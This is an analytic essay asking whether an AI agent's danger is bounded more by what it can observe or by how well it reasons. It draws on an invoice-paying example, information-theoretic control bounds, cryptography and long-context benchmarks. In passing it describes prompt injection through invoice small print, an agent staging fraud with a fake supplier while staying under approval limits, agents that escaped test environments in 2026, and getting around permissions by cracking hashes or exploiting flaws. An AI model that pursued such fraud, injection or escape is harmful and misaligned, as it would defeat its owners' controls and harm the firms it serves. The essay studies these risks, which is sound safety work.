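# Does What an AI Agent Can See Limit Its Danger More Than How Well It Reasons?

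## What are context breadth and reasoning depth, and why might either limit danger?

An AI *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. The model reads its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out through software, reads the result, and repeats this until the job ends. Companies already use agents to write code and do office work. To do serious harm on its own, an agent would need both access to the relevant part of the world and the ability to reason through many steps without going wrong. Which of the two limits danger more is an open question. If access is the tighter limit, permissions and firewalls can provide most of the protection, but if reasoning ability is, their share will shrink as models improve.

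### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. A language model only reads and writes text, so the company gives it *tools*, programs that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. One searches the accounts mailbox, one looks up purchase orders, and one submits payments to the bank. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as language models using tools in a loop.

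Suppose a company's AI agent receives an emailed invoice for €4,200. It reads the email, requests the matching purchase order, checks that the amounts agree, compares the bank details with those on file, submits the payment and reads the bank's confirmation. The result of each action is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Models process text as *tokens*, chunks of a few characters each, and the *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. The company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the emails and every result so far must all fit in this window.

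After a few hundred invoices, the agent's context window is full. One remedy is *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarises its own history and continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The agent can also keep notes in a file outside the window ("supplier 114 changed banks in March") and read them back when it needs them. Both methods lose some information. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. In accounts work, that detail could well be the phone call that explains why a supplier's bank details changed.

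### Seeing, keeping in use, and doing

The agent's *observation scope* is everything it can read: files, messages, databases, networks and its own records. The whole accounts mailbox falls within it, even if the agent has opened only ten emails. *Usable context* is the text in its window that the model can reliably find and reason with. This is usually less than the window holds, because recall gets worse as the window fills. Anthropic reports this decline in all models, though it is steeper in some than in others. It attributes the decline partly to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which relates every token to every other. A text of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ such pairs, so ten times the text means a hundred times the pairs.

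*Context breadth* is what an agent can see (its observation scope) and keep in use (its usable context). It is separate from *action scope*, which is everything the agent can change through its tools, accounts and connections.

Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the company lets the agent read the personnel files, its observation scope grows, but it can still change only payments. If the company instead leaves permissions alone and adds five years of old correspondence to the context window, usable context shrinks, and the model may miss a supplier's warning about a fraudster even though the warning is in the text. Raising the payment limit from €5,000 to €500,000 affects only action scope.

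Admittedly, what an agent can see overlaps with what it can do. An agent can use a web browser both to read and to act, and if it finds a password in an old email, it can type it into a login page. Context breadth also excludes much of what a model learned in training, such as how banks work and what invoice fraud looks like. Narrowing the observation scope hides the details of this particular company, but no permission setting removes that general knowledge.

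### Getting the steps right, and being inclined to take them

*Reasoning depth* is how many dependent steps of thought or action an agent can get right in a row. The steps in the invoice job depend on one another: if the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order, neither its check on the amount nor the payment can be trusted. Depth depends on *per-step reliability*, $p$, the probability that the agent gets one step right. If errors are independent and never corrected, the agent completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, it completes 20 steps 82% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula is a rough guide. Evaluators often report a *time horizon* instead, which is the length of task an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured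 by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Theft also requires reasoning depth. To steal money through a fake supplier, the agent would have to create the supplier, produce an order that passes the checks, keep each payment under the limit for human approval, and leave a ledger that still adds up when an auditor reviews it. A mistake at any step may trigger an alert.

*Propensity* is how likely a model is to take a harmful action that is open to it and within its ability. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capability, which shows in how success varies with a task's demands, from propensity, which shows in how behaviour varies with incentives. For example, adding a third ledger that must agree with the other two makes the fraud harder, while telling the agent that its department will close unless costs fall by Friday may make the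 fraud more tempting without making it harder. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats a model's capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, as the law firm BCLP notes.

An agent can cause harm even if its model has no bad inclination. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, an attacker could add small print to an invoice telling the agent to use a new bank account, and a model that fell for it would send the payment there.

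### The access view

On the access view, an agent cannot exploit what it cannot see, so access sets the bound. Harming a particular company often depends on arbitrary facts, such as an account number, or which manager approves large payments and when she is on holiday. Nobody can derive a random sixteen-character password by thinking hard. A brilliant agent that sees one invoice at a time and can pay only suppliers already on file, up to the amount of the order, can do about as much damage as a mediocre agent with the same access. At worst, either would pay the wrong known supplier. But a mediocre agent with the full mailbox and an unlimited bank login could ruin the firm by accident.

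The view also has practical appeal because an owner can set and check an agent's access but cannot temporarily lower a model's intelligence. Computer security has long relied on *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires.

*The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* (Sancho, 2026) argues that "intelligence is no longer the primary security question. Authority is." David Sancho is a threat researcher at TrendAI, a security company with a commercial interest in that conclusion. He wrote after the testing incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their intended test environments. He argued that companies should worry about what a model can reach, which permissions it holds and how they enforce them. His evidence is mixed. By his account, Anthropic's models reached outside systems through a misconfigured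 environment, which supports his thesis, but OpenAI's model found and exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, which supports it much less. Sancho grants that these are different classes of failure but draws the same lesson from both. His use of "authority" also does not separate observation scope from action scope.

### The capability view

On the capability view, an agent that reasons well enough infers or obtains the information it lacks, so its capability determines how dangerous it can be, and any limit on its access is temporary.

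An agent may be able to infer facts it was never shown. The dates on a year of invoices, for example, may reveal when the approving manager goes on holiday, even if the agent never saw her calendar. *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, takes this idea to an extreme. The stars begin to flicker, one bit per second, and an unusually clever human civilisation spends decades studying the signal. From a few instalments of about half a megabyte each, physicists work out much of the physics of the universe that sent the message, and their descendants eventually trick their way out into it. Yudkowsky concedes that finite data limits what can be inferred, since one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, but he claims the limit is far higher than people imagine. The story is not evidence that any real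 system comes near that limit, but it does expose a gap in the access view, because an agent with limited data may still be able to infer enough to do harm.

Obtaining is the other route, and probably the stronger one, because it works even on the random password. An agent can ask a colleague for the password, find it in a log file or break the system that checks it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, has an example close to the invoice case. Someone hires Bob as a contractor and doesn't give him access to the company bank account. This keeps Bob out only because he is a poor hacker. If he were better at it, he might have access anyway, without his employer knowing. So whether an agent can reach the account depends partly on its skill, and a new model can gain access even if no permissions change.

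### Where the two views come from

Both ideas appear in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on how people might control a machine much smarter than themselves. John Danaher, who summarised the chapter that year for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes an AI as having a sensor, a processor and an actuator. In his description, an AI with plenty of intelligence, the right information and a wide array of actuators would be a threat, and whether it is inclined to be one is a separate question. Intelligence, information, actuators and inclination closely match reasoning depth, observation scope, action scope and propensity.

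Bostrom uses "stunting" to mean deliberately hampering an AI system, either by giving it slow hardware or less memory, or by restricting its information, for instance to facts about peptide chemistry. He thought it would be hard to stunt a system enough that it couldn't overcome the handicap without reducing it to just another piece of dumb software. Restricting data may also fail because a sufficiently intelligent system could infer other facts from a dataset that looks narrow. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group that went through his book in 2014, compares capability control in general to slowing down AI research, which helps buy time but isn't a solution in itself.

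Carlsmith later identified three properties of the AI systems that worry him. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Carlsmith doubts that an owner could withhold strategic awareness by restricting what an agent sees, because a system trained on huge amounts of internet text is likely to learn about its situation. For example, the invoice agent has learned from its training that companies have finance directors, even though it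 has never seen the company's organisation chart.

Nobody seems to have defended the exact comparative claim, that context breadth limits an agent's danger more than reasoning depth does. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, comes nearest. His target was Bostrom's scenario of a machine that rewrites itself into ever greater intelligence. Much of intelligence is prediction, he reasoned, and he modelled prediction with Bayes' rule:

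$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(D)}$$

Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $D$ is the data. A system could improve its predictions by computing the formula more accurately, until the computation is exact. It could also compute faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior, $P(H)$, because the prior is by definition whatever it believed before the data came in. The remaining way to improve is to get better data, which has to come from outside the system. Benthall concluded that concern about superintelligence should be directed toward policy on data access and storage.

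Benthall's argument only partly supports the access view. It concerns a system improving itself by thought alone, and Benthall says that nobody can assume how hard data is to collect without modelling the system's environment. An agent with a mailbox and a browser may be able to get more data with a single tool call. Yudkowsky's point also applies here, since a ceiling of perfect computation doesn't help much if current systems are far below it.

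### What would tell them apart

A distinction from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, makes the disagreement more exact. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, call the resources and opportunities open to a system its "affordances", and they sort capabilities by how these come in. *Contextual* capabilities are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable* capabilities add whatever it could do after using those affordances to get more. *Absolute* capabilities are what it could do given any affordances whatever. Each set contains the one before:

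$$\text{contextual} \subseteq \text{reachable} \subseteq \text{absolute}$$

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues gave the example of a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse to a calculator. The invoice agent's contextual capabilities might stop at paying known suppliers, while its reachable ones include anything it could do after persuading the IT desk to give it an administrator's login. Absolute capability and affordances are independent by definition, but reachable capabilities depend on both, because some agents are much better than others at gaining new affordances. The access view depends on an agent's reachable capabilities staying close to its contextual ones in a well-built environment. On the capability view, they grow towards its absolute capabilities as models improve.

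People can test this. To measure any disposition, Voudouris and colleagues recommend holding the system fixed, varying one feature of its surroundings and recording how the probability of the behaviour changes. They write this probability as $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, where $v$ is the behaviour, $\pi$ the features of the context and $\theta$ the properties of the system. For the invoice agent, this means running one model with access to a single invoice, then adding the mailbox, then the personnel files, and counting the harmful outcomes each time. A second experiment would keep access limited to the single invoice and swap in stronger models. If harm rises steeply with access but barely changes between models, that would support the access view. The capability view would gain support if a new model did damage with the same narrow access that had kept its predecessor from doing any.

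Swapping models is the harder of the two comparisons to interpret. A stronger model usually reasons more deeply and can also use more context, so a difference in results doesn't by itself show which of the two mattered. The new model may also differ in its propensity to cause harm, so if it causes none, the reason could be either inability or low propensity.

Where nobody has run the experiment, the evidence has to come from real incidents. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Badal Bhushan (2026), who designs identity and authorisation systems for companies, distinguishes agents that defeat security controls to widen their access from agents that misuse access they already have. An incident of the first kind supports the capability view, because the agent got past a limit its owner had set. An incident of the second kind supports the access view, provided that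 narrower permissions would have stopped the same model from doing the same thing.

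## Does limited information put a ceiling on what any agent can do?

The access view has a mathematical version. In control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a desired state, a *controller* is anything that acts on the system, from a thermostat to an AI agent. Touchette and Lloyd proved that what a controller observes limits how much order it can impose, however clever it is, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They gave a second proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

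### The Touchette-Lloyd bound

Touchette and Lloyd measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If a system is in state $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, ten tosses have ten bits, and a system whose state is certain has none. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

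$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C)$$

Here $C$ is the controller's internal state after it has looked at the system, which settles what it does next. $H(X \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the system that remains for someone who knows $C$. A controller that takes a system from many possible states to a single desired one has reduced its entropy, and Touchette and Lloyd treated this ability as a prerequisite for control. Their bound is

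$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the entropy reduction that a controller achieves when it observes the system before acting. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the largest reduction that any controller with the same actions could achieve without observing the system. Each bit of information about the system therefore adds at most one bit of entropy reduction to that maximum.

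Suppose a panel has $n$ lamps, each on or off at random, and an agent wants them all off. Each lamp has a button that switches it between on and off. With ten lamps there are 1,024 equally likely arrangements, so the entropy is ten bits. If the agent can't see any of the lamps, all 1,024 arrangements stay equally likely whichever buttons it presses. If it can see three, it turns off the lit ones among them, which leaves seven bits of entropy and raises its chance of getting every lamp off from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128. In general, seeing $k$ of $n$ lamps leaves $n-k$ bits. A superintelligence that saw the same three lamps could do no better, and it would do worse with a faulty sensor. If each reading is wrong 11% of the time, seeing a lamp removes only about half a bit of entropy.

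The bound holds because a controller that has seen something is in the same position as a blind controller facing a narrower range of possible states. It can therefore remove at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ more entropy. Averaged over everything the controller might see, the total reduction is at most $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ plus the average narrowing, which is the mutual information.

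The inequality has no term for reasoning ability. Thinking harder about an observation cannot add information about the system, so $I(X;C)$ never exceeds the information the observation carried. The blind maximum depends on action scope, and observation scope caps $I(X;C)$. Reasoning depth affects only how close an agent gets to the ceiling.

### What an agent can do blind

The lamp agent was helpless without sight because its buttons could only swap one arrangement for another. With a master switch that turned every lamp off, it could darken the panel without observing anything. Touchette and Lloyd likewise point out that an action that sends every state to the same result needs no information.

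Deleting a database is an action of this kind. An agent that cannot read any of the records can still delete a million of them if it has permission to run the command. The blind maximum is then the entire entropy of the database, so the bound rules out nothing. The bound also doesn't limit damage that increases entropy, such as overwriting every record with random characters.

Selective harm is different because the agent has to know what to target. To hide a fraud by deleting the twelve incriminating invoices among a million records, an agent needs about 210 bits of information to identify them. Limiting what an agent can see therefore does far more to prevent embezzlement than to prevent vandalism, which the owner has to address by restricting the agent's actions.

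Passwords show another weakness in the bound as a guide to security. Suppose the delete command requires a random password of sixteen keyboard characters, which has about 105 bits of entropy. A blind agent has about a 1 in $4 \times 10^{31}$ chance of guessing it. An agent that reads the password in an old email can wipe the database, which may hold trillions of bits. This seems to conflict with the bound, under which each bit of information yields at most one bit of effect.

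The answer is that Touchette and Lloyd took the blind maximum over every possible starting distribution, including one in which the password happens to be whatever the blind agent types, which makes the baseline very large. *Proof Explained*, a tutorial on the theorem, shows that the inequality fails if the baseline uses only the actual starting distribution. In its example, the state is a five-bit string, a correct guess resets the string to zeros, and a wrong guess replaces it with a random nonzero string. If the string is equally likely to be either of two values, an agent that gets the one bit identifying the value can reduce entropy by about 3.5 bits more than the best blind guess does. A few bits can therefore make a large difference if they are the right ones, so an owner can't judge the danger of letting an agent read a mailbox by the mailbox's size.

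### Longer tasks and other goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that the 2004 model covers only entropy reduction over a single step. An office agent takes many steps and isn't asked to minimise entropy.

Roboticists have since derived ceilings for more ordinary goals. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, defined the amount of task-relevant information that a sensor provides and showed that it caps the highest expected reward. They proved this for one-step decisions, then extended it to longer tasks, with examples that included a robot catching a falling object. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, put a floor under the expected cost $J^\star$ of even the best controller:

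$$J^\star \ge \sup_{\beta>0}\left\{F_\beta - \frac{\bar I}{\beta}\right\}$$

$\bar I$ caps the total information the sensor can supply over the task. $F_\beta$ is the cost of the best plan made without using the sensor, averaged in a way that gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, and $\beta$ sets how much extra. When the sensor supplies nothing, the floor equals the expected cost of the best fixed plan, and it falls as information increases. Measurement uncertainty limits any controller, in the paper's words, "regardless of its computational sophistication". On a simple problem with a known best cost, the floor reached over 80% of that cost at moderate sensor noise, so the limit can be tight. It can't be calculated for the invoice agent, because nobody has the required probability distribution over everything its mailbox might contain.

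Harwood and colleagues asked how much an agent must know about its world to act perfectly in it. They considered an environment with $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each, and assumed complete ignorance at the start about what the actions do. They proved that a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) that is optimal for a given reward carries exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits.

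An agent doesn't need to get all those bits from its current surroundings, because a language model already has general knowledge from its training. In the Touchette-Lloyd bound, this knowledge narrows the starting distribution $p(x)$ before the agent observes anything. Restricting what the agent can observe therefore limits only the information it can add to that knowledge.

### Two kinds of secret

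All these results count information without regard to how hard it is to use. Cryptography shows how much that leaves out.

In a *one-time pad*, the sender combines a message with a random key of the same length. To send the PIN 4821 with the key 3581, she adds each digit of the PIN to the matching digit of the key and drops any tens, which gives 7302. An eavesdropper who sees 7302 learns nothing, because every PIN fits it equally well. The PIN could be 0000 with the key 7302, or 9999 with the key 8413. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that the mutual information between the message and the ciphertext (the encrypted message) is zero. A machine with unlimited computing power could list all 10,000 PINs, but the ciphertext wouldn't help it pick the right one. The guarantee fails if the key isn't random, if the eavesdropper sees it, or if the sender uses it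 twice.

In *public-key encryption*, by contrast, no information is missing, because the public key determines the private one. The owner publishes the first key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the second for decrypting. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. If the product is 3,233, a person can find 53 and 61 by hand, but real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which are enormously harder to factor. Only that difficulty protects the private key. A better algorithm can reduce the difficulty of such calculations, as an Anthropic model's November 2026 results did for certain lattice problems used in newer encryption.

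Most everyday encryption is closer to RSA than to the one-time pad. It protects long messages with a short key, so in principle only one key will usually turn the ciphertext into sensible text.

Other protections divide along the same line:

| Protection | What keeps the agent out | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| One-time pad | Missing information | Seeing the key, or its reuse |
| Random password with few login attempts | Missing information | Finding the password written down |
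| Password hashes in a stolen file | Hard computation | Testing guesses until one matches |
| Public-key encryption | Hard computation | A better algorithm or faster machine |
| Records with the names removed | Hard reasoning, if the details fit only one person | Matching the details with other data |
| File permissions and firewalls | Missing information, while the software works | Finding a flaw in the software |

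A *hash* is a scrambled version of a password that lets a login system check the password without storing it. Without the file of hashes, an agent has to try its guesses on the login system, which can lock it out after five wrong ones. With the file, it can test guesses on its own computer, where the lockout doesn't apply. It will probably find a weak password such as "Summer2026!" this way, but it won't find a long random one.

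File permissions are the most important case for AI agents. An agent can't deduce the contents of a random file that it has no permission to read, but it may be able to get around the permission by finding a flaw in the software that enforces it. Any such flaw is there in the code, which anyone can read if the program is open source, so the protection depends on how hard the flaws are to find. The OpenAI model that got through during testing in 2026 exploited a previously unknown flaw of this kind. The access view's guarantee is therefore strict only where the information is truly absent and the agent has no route to it, and better reasoning weakens the protection everywhere else.

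### How much can a superior reasoner extract?

Even if limited information does put a ceiling on what an agent can do, that ceiling may be too high to be reassuring. Yudkowsky argues this in *That Alien Message*, his story about the flickering stars. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

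Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal procedure that no real computer could carry out. It considers every computable hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight at the start and updates on every bit of data. The laws of physics are fairly short when written down, and a few images contain millions of bits, so the amount of data isn't the obstacle. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data compared with this ideal. Researchers in the story test their theories by showing new students the first 32 rows of an instalment and checking how well the students' models predict the other 224.

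The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two apples filmed side by side fall without visibly moving toward each other. The pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The video also fits many other theories, such as that the ground exerts a constant force or that the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Extra frames would help less and less, since the twenty-first mostly repeats the first twenty. The pictures of an apple and some grass that titotal used were generated by software that included neither Newtonian gravity nor relativity, so a machine that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about the simulated world.

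titotal concedes that Yudkowsky may have meant only that the machine would invent the equations. On that reading the claim is plausible. It is much less plausible that three frames would give the machine good reason to believe them, and an agent needs that if it is going to rely on them. An agent that can test its guesses is in a better position. If the invoice agent has narrowed the approving manager down to five people, it can simply email all five.

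Yudkowsky's argument works best for regularities, such as physical laws, grammar or the way companies usually organise their accounts, because almost any data provides some evidence about them. It doesn't extend to arbitrary facts such as a random account number, as Yudkowsky concedes when he says that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Most company secrets probably fall between these two, and experiments are needed to find out how well current models piece them together from scattered clues.

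Even the humans in his story need access to the aliens' world to escape, though they use their intelligence to get it. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the internet, read the aliens' physics papers and pay someone to mix vials that arrive by post.

### What chaos rules out

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an AI Impacts essay, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some tasks have a low ceiling even for a mind with unlimited computing power. Their main evidence is *chaos*, the exponential growth of small uncertainties in certain systems. Weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten they do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. Better instruments would help, but forecast length grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the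 forecast by about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely would extend it by about twenty. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from removing the error altogether.

Limited information does limit how well any agent can forecast, but how far that protects people is less clear. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though whether the whole brain does is unsettled. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder.

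Much harm doesn't require that kind of control. Suppose an agent sends a fraudulent link to 500 employees, each with an independent 2% chance of clicking. The agent can't predict who will click, but the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 24,000. Heninger and Johnson themselves note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when its details are not. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that a system asked for plans would produce ones that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. That seems correct for theft and sabotage, but less so for a scheme that depends on how one official will react next spring.

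An agent can also deal with chaos by continuing to observe the system, because steering a system takes much less information than forecasting it far ahead. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a standard example of chaos in which each value follows from the last by $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1-x_n)$. With $r$ at about 3.78, uncertainty grows by roughly 0.6 bits per step, so a controller needs at least that much new information at each step to hold the system in place. Their controller measured the current value and made small adjustments to $r$. It switched on at step 50 and held the value near 0.74 until step 150, when it switched off and the instability returned at once. An agent can do the same only where it can observe and act at every step. The invoice agent can't forecast a month of correspondence with a supplier, but it doesn't need to if it can read each reply before writing the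 next email.

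## How much of its context can a model use?

In the Touchette-Lloyd bound, an observation helps a controller only if it changes the controller's internal state. A language model can overlook an email in its context window, and how often it does so depends on the task. By 2025 leading models could nearly always find one distinctive sentence in a very long text, but they still make many mistakes when an answer depends on hundreds of scattered details.

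### How a model reads a long input

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, a mechanism called *attention* weighs up all the earlier tokens. It compares a list of numbers for the current position (the *query*) with a list for each earlier token (its *key*), and the better they match, the higher that token's score, $s_i$. The model then turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

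Attention scores each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from the tokens in proportion to those weights. Irrelevant tokens therefore take weight away from relevant ones. If one token scores 10 points more than each of the others, it gets 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% in a text of 100,000 and 2% in a text of a million. To keep its share, its lead would have to grow by about 2.3 points each time the text became ten times longer. Near-duplicates can split the weight in a text of any length. For example, if the context window contains a supplier's old and new bank details, and both match the query equally well, they get equal weight.

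Real models run many of these operations in parallel and in sequence, and training can sharpen the scores, so the decline needn't be this steep. Nobody has fully explained the decline. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites work that links it to limited bandwidth, meaning attention can carry only a bounded amount of information across a long input. That would explain why a model can look up one distant fact much more easily than it can combine a thousand.

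### Five tests, from easy to hard

The *Needle in a haystack* test hides one sentence in a long document and asks about it. The sentence might say that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week, and the question would ask for that tip. Even this was once hard for models. In 2023, Claude 2.1, with a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 27% on a similar test. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic raised the score to 98% by adding a few words to the prompt so that the answer began by announcing the most relevant sentence. The model could already find the sentence, but the original prompt didn't get it to do so reliably.

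*RULER* (2024) extends the needle-in-a-haystack test with more needles and links between them. In one of its tasks, the model reads a long text with lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" scattered through it, and must list every variable equal to 12345.

In *NoLiMa* (2025), the question and the needle share almost no words. For example, the model has to say which character has been to Helsinki when the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so it must know that the museum is in Helsinki. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, reports that 72.4% of NoLiMa items need such outside knowledge, so the test doesn't measure reading alone.

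*MRCR* (multi-round co-reference resolution) fills the context window with similar requests. For example, a user might ask for eight poems about rain during a long conversation, and the model would have to reproduce the fifth. All eight match the query, so the model also has to keep count.

*Graphwalks*, from OpenAI, fills the context window with one-way links between items with meaningless names, such as 4f2a → 91c0. In the easier version, the model lists an item's parents, meaning all the items that link to it. In the harder version, it does a *breadth-first search*, such as listing every item exactly three links from a starting point. Each step of the search depends on the one before, so one mistake can make the later ones wrong.

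In June 2026 Anthropic published Graphwalks scores for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5. The scores penalise both missing and wrong items, and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 | 83.3 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
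| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |

On million-token inputs, Mythos 5 was almost perfect at finding parents but much worse at following chains of links, so finding the relevant lines is no longer the main difficulty for a model this good. The drop in scores from 256,000 tokens to a million is harder to interpret because, as Chroma points out, a longer Graphwalks input contains a bigger graph, which makes the task itself harder. Scores from different companies are also only roughly comparable, because Anthropic took GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI and corrected an ambiguity in the scoring for its own models.

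Limits on usable context probably hinder some kinds of harm much more than others. Looking for a password in a mailbox is close to a needle task, which models do well. Keeping a fraud consistent with thousands of ledger entries is more like Graphwalks.

Models also have trouble noticing when text is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can compare a text with a copy that has parts removed and identify what is missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on, scored 96% on sequences of numbers but 40% on changes to computer code, in results that Willison reproduced. *AbsenceBench* suggests that this is because attention can only pick out passages that are present. The invoice agent could overlook a missing approval for the same reason.

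### What length does by itself

To separate the effect of input length from the difficulty of the task, Chroma kept the question and the needle the same and changed only the amount of text around them. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and 11 needle positions, using nearly 195,000 model calls.

In every experiment, accuracy fell as the text got longer. For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles, some close to the question in meaning and others only loosely related. In short texts, the better models could match even the loosely related needles to the question, but as the text grew, their accuracy fell faster on those than on the close ones. The needle's position made no notable difference.

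Chroma then added distractors, such as the classmate's worst writing advice or the best tip from a professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In the invoice job, a missing answer delays a payment, while a wrong one may send it to the wrong account. The models also did better when Chroma shuffled the surrounding sentences than when the text made sense. Chroma has no definitive explanation for this.

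In a more realistic experiment, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats, given either the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300. Every model family did better with the short version. Letting a model reason before answering helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although both were there.

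Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion that models should read less, but it published its code, so others can check the results. The bigger limitation is that all 18 models are more than a year old, so the study doesn't measure how steep the decline is in current models.

### What the newest models score

The only long-context test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, is ProgramBench. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new source code that behaves the same way, for programs as large as the database SQLite. Fable 5.1, which sometimes filled its whole window of a million tokens, passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, compared with 86.3% for Fable 5. ProgramBench is closer to real work than the graphs of meaningless names in Graphwalks, which Anthropic no longer relies on. But a failure is harder to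 diagnose, because the model may have lost track of the documentation or may just have programmed badly.

*MLCR-AA*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares how newer models from several companies answer questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurers review. An answer passes only if it is complete and doesn't contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each. GPT-6.2 Astra comes third on accuracy, with 96.7%, but isn't in the top three on pass rate. The highest completeness score is only 64.8%, from Sonnet 5.5.

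The leading models therefore seem to fail mostly by leaving things out. The accuracy figures may make them look slightly better than they are, since a short answer makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The length of the records may not be the main cause of the omissions, because the test doesn't compare long records with short ones and the medicine itself is difficult.

No Gemini 4 model is in the top three on any of these measures. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives that model a score of 53 on an earlier version of the firm's general Intelligence Index. One of that version's ten components was a test on documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the score is weak evidence of how well Gemini 4 uses a long context. The firm has dropped the test from the newer version.

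### Reading an agent's records

Tool results take up much of an agent's context window. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read records containing many such results, using a game of guessing a hidden Pokémon. In each round, the player searches for candidates with certain attributes, guesses one and learns how it compares with the target, for example that the type is right but a number is too low. A program plays the game, producing records of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The model under test then answers questions about a record, such as which candidate fits all the clues. The model never chooses a move, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well it acts.

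Scores dropped steeply as the records grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined markedly beyond 256,000 tokens, and at a million tokens Gemini scored below 40 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 below 30. Grok 4.1 did much better, still scoring above 50 at two million.

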